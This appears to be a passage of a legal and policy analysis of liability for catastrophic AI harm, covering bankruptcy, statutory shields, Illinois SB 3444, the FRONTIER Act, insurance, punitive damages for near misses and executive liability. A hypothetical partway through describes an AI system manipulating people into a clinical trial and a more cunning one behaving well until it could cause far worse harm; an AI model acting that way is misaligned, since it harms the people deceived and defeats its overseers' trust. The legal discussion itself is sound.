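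Bankruptcy law provides for an independent ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy, but it has no similar procedure for dangerous software. The best-qualified buyers would be rivals such as Google, which have the necessary security and chips, but selling to them would leave fewer developers and could draw an antitrust challenge.

The victims could instead own the company through a trust, as Manville's did. The trust would profit from rapid sales of the model that had injured them. Manville's managers built their business plan around paying dividends to the trust, according to JM Retirees (1993). A foundation like Knoa's owner has less reason to push for rapid sales, but a business that does not maximize profits raises less money for victims.

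#### Safety duties during and after the case

A bankruptcy filing stops a state from collecting an old fine ahead of other creditors, but not from enforcing health and safety rules. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Florida could keep seeking an order for independent guardrails at the company. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt company's trustee could not abandon contaminated property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. By analogy, a bankrupt developer could not leave its model weights unguarded if state law required it to secure them, though no court seems to have applied the rule to software.

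A bankruptcy judge has much less power to create new duties. The Congressional Research Service expects the *Purdue* ruling to make judges more cautious about plan terms that the bankruptcy statute does not explicitly authorize. Duties that the parties agree to are safer. Knoa Pharma (2026) says that the Justice Department, the states and victims all helped set up the company. States with large claims against an AI developer could similarly shape its plan by refusing to support one without outside testing and a monitor. Some victims might vote against those terms, because any safeguard that delayed a model release would also delay their payments.

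## Liability limits and rescues by government

A bankruptcy court can take a company away from its owners, but it cannot cancel a healthy company's debts or make taxpayers pay the victims, as a legislature can. When lawsuits, or the fear of them, threatened a whole industry, a legislature often decided the outcome, as California's did with its wildfire fund. Four federal statutes show how much the terms of such laws can vary.

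### Nuclear power

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, but a March 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers such as Westinghouse said they would not risk their companies on those terms.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large nuclear plants to buy $60 million of insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody was liable for damages above the total of $560 million. That total was 8% of the property damage in the worst case of a study the Atomic Energy Commission had published earlier that year.

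Congress has since replaced the government's money with the industry's, and the system for large reactors now has three layers:

1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If claims exceed that, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly payments of no more than about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
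3. Above that, nobody is liable. Congress has promised to do whatever it finds necessary to compensate the public, but no victim could enforce the promise in court.

A $10 billion accident would cost the industry about $100 million per reactor. Careless and careful operators would contribute the same amount, so the second layer does little to punish carelessness, but it gives operators a strong interest in one another's safety. Insurers paid roughly $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to PPC Land (2026). After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Trout notes that the institute once showed a utility's board the warnings its managers had ignored, and two top executives lost their jobs as a result.

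In the 1970s, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap. A federal trial judge held it unconstitutional, partly because it would encourage carelessness. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could reasonably conclude that companies would not build reactors without a cap on liability, and that an accident costing more than $560 million was unlikely. He also thought victims got a fair substitute for the right they lost. They could claim from a guaranteed fund instead of suing a utility that might be bankrupt, and they would not need to prove negligence after a serious accident because the operator had to give up most of its defenses.

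Burger answered the concern about carelessness by saying that the government's safety licensing was as strict as before and that an accident might bankrupt the utility anyway. The second point is much weaker for AI, because a model still works after it helps someone build a weapon, whereas a reactor that melts down stops earning money.

The Court did not decide whether Congress has to give victims anything in return for a limit on their rights.

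### Vaccines, airlines and guns

In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, saying it had caused brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

In 1986 Congress created a program that compensates people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault. The money comes from a tax on vaccines, 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, and the program has paid out more than $5 billion. Claimants must apply to the program first. They can reject the result and sue, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot argue that a vaccine's design was unsafe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that nobody would be left to make manufacturers adopt better designs. In the 1990s, manufacturers switched to a whooping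 cough vaccine with fewer side effects, so lawsuits were not the only source of improvement.

On September 22, 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability for the four hijacked flights to their insurance coverage, about $1.5 billion per plane. No court had yet considered whether the airlines had been careless. The same law gave the airline industry $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

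After the September 11 attacks, Congress set up a taxpayer-funded program for the victims. About 97% of the families of the dead accepted payment and in return gave up the right to sue the airlines. The program paid out about $7 billion.

Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. A 2005 law blocked most suits over crimes committed with guns and required courts to dismiss those already under way. It also required dealers to supply a lock with each handgun, but it created no fund to compensate victims. One exception allows suits against companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to obtain $73 million from Remington's insurers in 2022.

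| | Who compensates victims | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Operators and their insurers | All, up to the cap |
| Vaccines, 1986 | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax | Some, such as those over a badly made batch |
| Airlines, 2001 | Taxpayers, or the airlines' insurers | All, up to the insurance |
| Guns, 2005 | Nobody | A few exceptions |

Three of the statutes replaced liability with another source of payment, while the gun law removed it without a replacement. But a fund that compensates victims does not necessarily deter anyone. The tax is the same on a dangerous vaccine as on a safe one, and taxpayers, not airlines, funded the aviation program. Nuclear power, vaccines and aviation had strong safety regulators to make up for this. Gun makers have no such regulator, because Congress has barred the federal agency for consumer product safety from regulating guns.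 AI developers are closer to gun makers in this respect, since no agency has to approve a model before its release.

### OpenAI's Illinois bill

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, a liability shield for AI developers. It covered "critical harm", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

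A developer would not be liable for such a disaster unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In exchange, it would have to publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a summary of its test results when it released the model. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the developer would choose these itself and could redact trade secrets. It could also skip the protocol and the summary if it did not foresee that a new model would be materially riskier than one it had already evaluated.

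The shield covered only large harms. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage would owe all of it, while one whose model did $1.1 billion of damage would owe nothing. This is a more extreme version of the rule Judge Meyer attacked in the New York blackout case, which reduced a company's responsibility as the number of victims grew.

OpenAI backed the bill. One of its staff testified that inconsistent state rules could "create friction without meaningfully improving safety", PPC Land reports. OpenAI had already asked for a similar federal arrangement, a voluntary partnership in which companies would share knowledge with the government in exchange for protection from liability, according to TechSpot.

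Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the company supported a competing bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Munis also quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who said that fault typically does not matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent would be very hard where AI is involved.

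The bill failed. Cunningham himself had said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists several missed committee deadlines and no vote, and on May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills.

Illinois instead passed a law requiring independent safety audits, which both companies endorsed, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The law gives injured people no new right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, but it doesn't take away the claims they already have. The episode suggests that a liability shield is hard to pass while no disaster has happened and no developer is in trouble. Congress protected the airlines after a disaster, when they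 were in trouble.

### Proposals in Congress

The federal debate is mostly about preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. Tort law is largely state law, so a broad enough preemption clause could end most suits against developers even if it didn't mention damages.

In March 2026 the White House published a non-binding framework for AI legislation that warns against "open-ended liability" (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* lists three subjects that the framework would put off limits to the states, including developers' liability for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted that limit and a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the victims could lose their negligence claim against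 the developer. The result would resemble the gun law, especially if Congress provided no other source of payment.

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in July appears narrower. According to PRIA's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, it would stop states from creating new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but states could still enforce general laws. Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive.

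The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make licensed verification organizations, which audit AI models, immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would pay no damages, although it could still lose its license.

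The same bill would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, during which courts generally could not block it. Later orders could last 90 days each and be renewed. Florida has to persuade a judge that harm is likely and that an order would serve the public, whereas the secretary would need only a written finding, which a court could overturn if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

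Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on deterrence would depend mainly on whether victims could sue for a breach of the new duty. If only the government could sue, and the bill also overrode state tort law, a developer might face a fine instead of a trillion-dollar claim.

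Other proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers under federal law and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such suits easier (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model bill imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

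Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Protection in exchange for certified care

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposes a stricter bargain than SB 3444, which relies on a protocol developers write themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In exchange, it could not be sued in tort for what users did with its models.

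Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for a single government regulator, and that competing private bodies could try out different methods. He says they could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. The protection applies only to misuse by users, so it would probably not cover an agent that broke into another company's computers without being asked to.

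Certification would also remove the risk that a jury blames a careful developer, a risk that weakened the case for the advanced safety regime in the worked example. It would spare judges from choosing between ruining a careful developer and bending the law to save it.

Developers will join Ball's bargain only if they are afraid of being sued. Suppose certification requires the advanced regime, which costs $50 million, and all the harm would come from misuse. A developer with $5 billion at stake under strict liability would join, because its best alternative would cost $60 million. If it expected courts to collect only $0.8 billion, it could take no precautions and expect to pay $16 million, so it would stay out. The bargain therefore cannot substitute for courts that enforce liability.

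The certifiers' independence is also a problem, because they would compete for a few very large clients, as Arthur Andersen did, and a client could threaten to move to a more lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority. But if this exposed several leading developers to lawsuits at once, officials might hesitate for the same reasons as judges.

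Finally, the plan provides no money for victims. A certified developer's model could still contribute to a disaster, and the person who misused it would rarely be able to pay. Congress could fix this by adding a fund like the one for vaccine injuries.

### Liability on the nuclear model

Trout would keep liability and make it insurable. Under his proposal, a frontier developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Even with the cap, victims would collect more than they can now if it were set well above what developers could pay themselves and insurance covered the full amount.

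Trout also expects insurance to improve safety. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and premiums would make them pay for those risks anyway. Because no single insurer could cover such losses, insurers would have to pool their money. A pool has more reason to fund safety research because it has no competitors who would also benefit, and it can send engineers to inspect, as the nuclear insurers do.

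Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, doubts that the nuclear model would work for AI. According to PPC Land, he told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, but that nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. He said that if the government covered the most extreme losses without strict regulation, it would be giving up on preventing them. This is a strong objection to a government backstop, which Trout supports for risks that nobody can insure, but a weaker one to compulsory insurance alone. Trout says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

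The amount of coverage needed is a bigger difficulty. Insuring a developer for the $200 billion that Trout mentions would take 400 times the private insurance on a nuclear site. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's could supply more, but it would be split among about five developers instead of 95 reactors. After a $200 billion disaster, each developer would owe $40 billion, almost a third of OpenAI's cash, just as investors were losing confidence in the whole industry.

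A $200 billion cap is also too low now. Trout wanted a cap well above what the developers could pay, and in 2024 $200 billion met that condition. Anthropic now has more than that in cash alone, so the same cap would protect its owners from losing most of the company. A cap would have to rise with the developers' value, as the cap on nuclear liability rises with inflation.

A drawback of exclusive liability is that a hospital that connected an unreliable model to its drug pumps would owe its patients nothing if the accident counted as critical. Trout argues that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That is probably right about a self-spreading worm but less convincing about the drug pumps.

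### The government for OpenAI and against Anthropic

The executive branch can help a developer without Congress. On September 1, 2026, it took OpenAI's side in the copyright cases brought by the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. It adds that legal rules that make it significantly harder to build a strong American AI industry "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries.

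The filing is not binding, but it appears to be the government's first in any AI training case (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026). A *Times* spokesperson responded that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies (Constantin, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, 2026).

In a footnote, the department claimed that paying for licenses would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage, but it left open whether this would be an "existential threat" to the industry. It did not say that losing would ruin OpenAI. Its argument also covers only training, not the keeping of pirated books, for which Anthropic paid $1.5 billion.

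The department also did not offer a stronger form of help. When someone infringes a copyright for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the government, and only for money. A similar rule for patents protected the government's own BlackBerrys. In the OpenAI cases, the department stated that it had not authorized the copying, so OpenAI would still have to pay any damages.

Still, the filing matters because it addresses whether OpenAI is liable at all, and if the court is lenient on that question, the plaintiffs will recover nothing. Fair use also gives a sympathetic judge an easy way to be lenient, since courts may count the public benefits of copying. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the issue without a trial. On November 6 he accepted 56 outside briefs, and he had not ruled by November 11, when Hendrix (2026) described the dispute in *Friends of the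 Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

Less than three months before that filing, the same administration had shut down part of a leading developer's business. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Zimmermann notes that the models returned on July 1, after Anthropic added safeguards.

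A plaintiff asking for an order against a developer could point out that the government stopped Anthropic from selling its best products for 19 days, and that five months later investors bought a record amount of its shares. This suggests that an order to withdraw a model need not destroy the company, at least if the order is short and the company can end it by fixing the problem.

The 19 days of controls are weaker evidence that the government would let a court impose a ruinous judgment. Officials could lift the controls whenever they liked, which they could not do with a debt to private victims. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic before June, so a developer on better terms with it might expect gentler treatment. And Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, so the episode was an easy test of how much they depended on the company.

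## Penalties that do not threaten a company's survival

The Commerce Department's 19-day ban cost Anthropic sales without endangering the company. Courts could impose several other penalties that a developer would survive, and a judge who would never close OpenAI might be willing to impose them. These penalties matter for safety only if they are large enough to make a developer pay for precautions against a disaster.

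### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer may be unable to pay for a disaster its model causes (the judgment-proof problem), and in the worst case no court would be functioning. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should therefore act earlier, when a model does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done a much larger one. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages equal to the expected harm for which courts could never collect damages.

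He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with serious side effects. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do something far worse, and the developer took that risk when it released the model.

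Suppose the patients' injuries come to $100 million and releasing the model also created a 1% chance of $1 trillion of harm. If courts could collect nothing after such a disaster, the uncollectable expected loss is $10 billion. The developer would pay $10.1 billion in total, which OpenAI or Anthropic could cover with cash.

If each incident has a 1% chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, there will be about 100 near misses for every disaster, so punitive awards of $10 billion each would add up to the full $1 trillion. Weil concedes that his plan depends on near misses being this common. Punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, but with only ten, the damages probably could not make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

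In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uncollectable expected harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. EP measures how much the precautions that would have protected this plaintiff would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harm. If CT is $100 million, a patient with $1 million of injuries and an EP equal to EA would receive $100 million. If the patient's EP were half of EA, the award would be $50 million.

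The last term is meant to stop a developer from gaming the formula by preventing small, visible incidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this could happen, and replies that the formula must give heavy weight to the link between small incidents and catastrophic risk. That reply is right in theory, but a jury would have to measure the link, which AI researchers cannot yet do well.

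#### What the Constitution allows

In the example, the punitive damages are 100 times the compensation. The main obstacle to such an award is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle a claim against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, although he was almost certain to lose at trial. Utah's highest court approved $1 million in compensation for the Campbells and $145 million in punitive damages.

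The justices struck down the punitive award. They set no fixed limit, but they said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. When the compensation is already substantial, they said, the limit might be an equal amount. The patients in the example could therefore expect at most about $900 million in punitive damages, and perhaps only $100 million.

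The Utah Supreme Court had defended the award partly by reasoning that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases, but this did not persuade the U.S. Supreme Court. Economists make the same argument for raising damages when most wrongdoing escapes liability, and Weil extends it to harms so large that the damages could not be collected.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more direct problem for Weil. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that potential harm counts toward the size of an award only if it threatened the plaintiff. Nearly everyone a trillion-dollar disaster would hurt is outside the patients' lawsuit.

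A jury may still consider the risk to the public when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was. Oregon's highest court later upheld the same award on other grounds, leaving in place punitive damages of about 97 times the compensation.

The best precedent for Weil is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company used a worthless deed to try to cut the royalties it owed. The Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages, although the actual damages were $19,000. Three justices compared the award with the millions that the victim would have lost if the scheme had worked. They quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but who deserves to pay thousands. A careless AI release resembles the gunshot, but *Williams* has since narrowed the potential harm that counts. The oil company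 had also acted with malice, not just carelessness.

State law usually reserves punitive damages for recklessness or worse, but Weil's reasoning applies to careful developers too. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not occur. Weil suggests that experts test whether the model could have carried out each catastrophic act and how likely it was to try, using only what the developer knew or should have known at the time. If the plaintiffs' expert put the chance at 1% and the developer's expert at 0.01%, the award could range from $100 million to $10 billion.

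A statute with large civil penalties for dangerous releases would help to justify larger punitive awards, because the Supreme Court also compares those awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes sending part of the award to an AI safety fund, which would also reduce the windfall to the patients.

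Even within the constitutional limits, awards for near misses could deter developers more than the threat of a judgment after a disaster. If a developer expects courts to collect only $0.8 billion after a disaster, a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $8 million. A near miss that led to a $1 billion award, including $900 million in punitive damages, would cost 125 times as much, and the patients' $100 million in compensation alone would cost more than 12 times as much. Ordinary lawsuits over small incidents may therefore be the most useful part of the present system, if the same precautions prevent both small incidents and disasters.

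### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would raise the required coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Judges have less reason to avoid enforcing liability when an insurer pays.

If the developer in the worked example had to buy $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $200 million with no precautions, $100 million with the basic safety regime, $50 million with the advanced one and $10 million with the comprehensive one. Including the cost of the precautions, the advanced regime would be the cheapest, at $100 million in total. The same developer bought no precautions when it expected courts to collect only $0.8 billion.

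This result holds only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it charged $200 million regardless, the developer would save nothing by taking precautions. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it grows with the amount of cover. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, says insurers fight it by leaving the customer with part of each loss, inspecting, adjusting premiums, refusing bad risks and paying for safety research. He also acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced cover to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

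Trout concludes that insurance improves safety most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to punish companies for these and managers tend to underestimate them. He warns against a broad requirement to insure against all AI harms, because insurers could meet it with shallow policies. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and leads to a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one business they insure, because they leave the risk with that business.

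The insurance market is far from providing this. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter said the true figure was much lower. A $300 million policy would pay 0.15% of a $200 billion loss. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has since offered them wording that excludes claims over generative AI.

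A minimum capital rule would avoid the shortage of insurance cover, but Anthropic and OpenAI already hold more cash than any likely minimum, so it would mainly affect smaller companies.

### Payment in shares or over time

A company can pay a debt without using cash by issuing new shares to the people it harmed. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed this as a criminal penalty called an equity fine. A large cash fine can lead a company to lay off workers or raise prices, but issuing new shares takes value only from existing shareholders. It also lets courts reach the value of the company's future profits, not just its current cash.

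If OpenAI doubled its number of shares and gave the new ones to victims, its existing owners would lose half the company, a stake worth $426 billion at its last valuation, while OpenAI would keep all its $130 billion in cash. The shares would be worth much less after a disaster, but even at a quarter of that valuation, half the company would be worth about $107 billion.

A judge cannot order a developer to pay victims in shares in an ordinary tort case, because damages are payable in money. The parties have to agree to it in a settlement, or a bankruptcy plan has to provide for it. A developer has little reason to agree unless it fears a cash judgment, and courts may be reluctant to carry out that threat. Shares can also be worth less than promised, as PG&E's fire victims learned. If the shares carried no votes and a trust had to sell them within a few years, victims would have less influence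 over safety decisions and less reason to want the company treated gently.

Payment over time is easier to arrange, but it weakens the penalty. Ten yearly payments of $1 billion are worth about $7 billion today at 7% interest. They are worth about $5 billion to investors who expect to earn 15% a year. Installments also turn the victims into creditors who need the company to survive, as happened to the states that settled with the tobacco companies.

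### Making executives pay

The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI and wants Sam Altman held personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Raine family's suit alleges more specifically that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

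Existing law allows claims against executives personally. Limited liability protects people who merely own shares, but an executive who takes part in a tort is liable for it alongside the company. The plaintiff has to tie the harm to the executive's own decision, which is hard in a large organization and easier in a company where the founder decides when to launch.

Personal liability can strongly deter executives even though none could pay for a catastrophe, because they risk their own money but spend the company's money on precautions. Suppose an executive owns 1% of a developer and would personally lose $400 million in a disaster. A $150 million precaution costs that executive only $1.5 million through the shares. If it cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points, it reduces the executive's expected loss by $1.6 million. The executive therefore has the same incentive to take precautions as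 a company with $40 billion at stake, which is enough to choose the comprehensive regime in the worked example.

Evidence from banking suggests that managers take less risk when their own wealth is exposed. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880, when bankers could be liable for some of their banks' losses. New marital property laws protected wives' wealth from creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

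Executives often don't pay these penalties themselves. Companies can usually cover the legal costs and damages of executives who acted in good faith, and insurers cover much of the rest. When Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, their insurers paid. The calculation here holds only if a law bans such cover, at least above some amount. A ban might also drive cautious people out of these jobs and leave overconfident people in them.

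### Monitors and limits on growth

Judges can appoint a monitor to check that a company obeys an injunction, and companies often accept one in a settlement. Judge Mehta's order against Google, for example, set up a committee of technical experts to help enforce it. The cost of a monitor is trivial for a frontier developer. In 2013 Apple complained about a bill of roughly $138,000 for the first two weeks of a monitor's work in an antitrust case, a rate of about $3.6 million a year.

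A monitor mainly improves the chance of catching bad conduct. For AI, the hard part is finding monitors who are both qualified and independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing groups, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. The groups also rely on the developers' goodwill for access to models. A court order would at least give a monitor a legal right to access models, including those a developer uses only internally.

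A limit on growth, like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, is much more costly. An order could freeze the computing power a developer uses for training, or bar new models until a monitor approves the safeguards. If a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue would otherwise have grown by 40%, holding its revenue flat would cost it $20 billion in sales in the first year.

Wells Fargo stayed profitable while its size was frozen, but OpenAI is losing money, and a long freeze could ruin it. A ban only on releasing new models would be safer because the developer could keep selling its existing ones. But customers would gradually switch to rivals with newer models, so a judge would have the same doubts about this ban as about an order to stop work altogether.

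### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty | Size of deterrent | Legal basis today | Exposure to judicial reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to about nine times the compensation, often less | Yes for recklessness, but not for risks to outsiders | Low for large developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Large if premiums track safety, but little cover exists | Needs a statute | Low, since the insurer pays |
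| Payment in shares | Up to most of the company's value | Settlement or bankruptcy plan | Medium, since owners agree only under threat |
| Payment over time | The debt, less 30% to 50% for a ten-year delay | Settlement or bankruptcy plan | Low |
| Executive liability | Large if nobody else can pay | Yes, for personal involvement | Low |
| Monitor | Small on its own | Injunction or settlement | Low |
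| Limit on growth or releases | Billions of dollars a year | Injunction or settlement | High |

The penalties that could deter most either need a new statute or leave judges worried that the company will collapse. Executive liability is the best penalty that courts could use now, and it would be much stronger if a statute limited executives' indemnities and insurance.

### Liability and what developers choose to find out

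Any penalty that depends on a harm being discovered gives the developer a reason to hide it. Ramakrishnan thinks this is liability's most troubling side effect. A developer that looks for dangers may create evidence that it knew about them, which a plaintiff can use to prove carelessness or recklessness, and it would have less evidence to hand over if it did not look. The same is true in other industries, but the public depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own products, because they employ most of the experts and only they have access to unreleased models.

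Florida's use of OpenAI's own disclosures against it gives other developers' lawyers a good argument for disclosing less. Weil's plan would strengthen that argument, because if a near miss costs a developer $1 billion instead of $100 million, the developer saves ten times as much by hiding it.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that openness can benefit companies. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where software makers must document every stage of their work for regulators, and argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty over liability. The argument is convincing for developers that expect their records to look good, but less so for one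 that suspects a test would produce bad results and can choose not to run it. Aviation firms do not have that choice, because regulators require the records.

A threat of ruin can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. Suppose it has $50 billion and expects to owe $60 billion, so its owners will be left with nothing. It could rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $40 billion and an 80% chance of losing $20 billion. On average this loses $8 billion. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $30 billion after paying the victims, and if it fails, they are no worse off. Ramakrishnan, borrowing a phrase from economics, calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Penalties that a company can survive spare customers and also avoid creating this temptation.

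Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could reduce these incentives. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired credible outside investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors could be personally liable if the company had no outside auditors, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

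The last of these has a useful side effect, since each developer's safeguards would raise the legal standard for its rivals. But it might also make developers reluctant to adopt or publicize new safeguards, if they expected competitors to copy them and so add to the original developer's obligations.

Ramakrishnan doubts such changes would be enough, because they take effect only after someone has been hurt and has won in court. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging too quickly for that. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent auditors or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

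Weil, who has called for tort law to be the centerpiece of AI governance, accepts part of this. He says that if near misses turn out to be rare, the country may need to require approval before release, as it does for new drugs. He also concedes, in a LawAI blog post, that liability does not hold a developer responsible for progress that pushes its rivals to hurry.

Such rules would also make courts' work easier. A judge punishing a company for skipping a required test does not have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, and can choose a penalty the company will survive.
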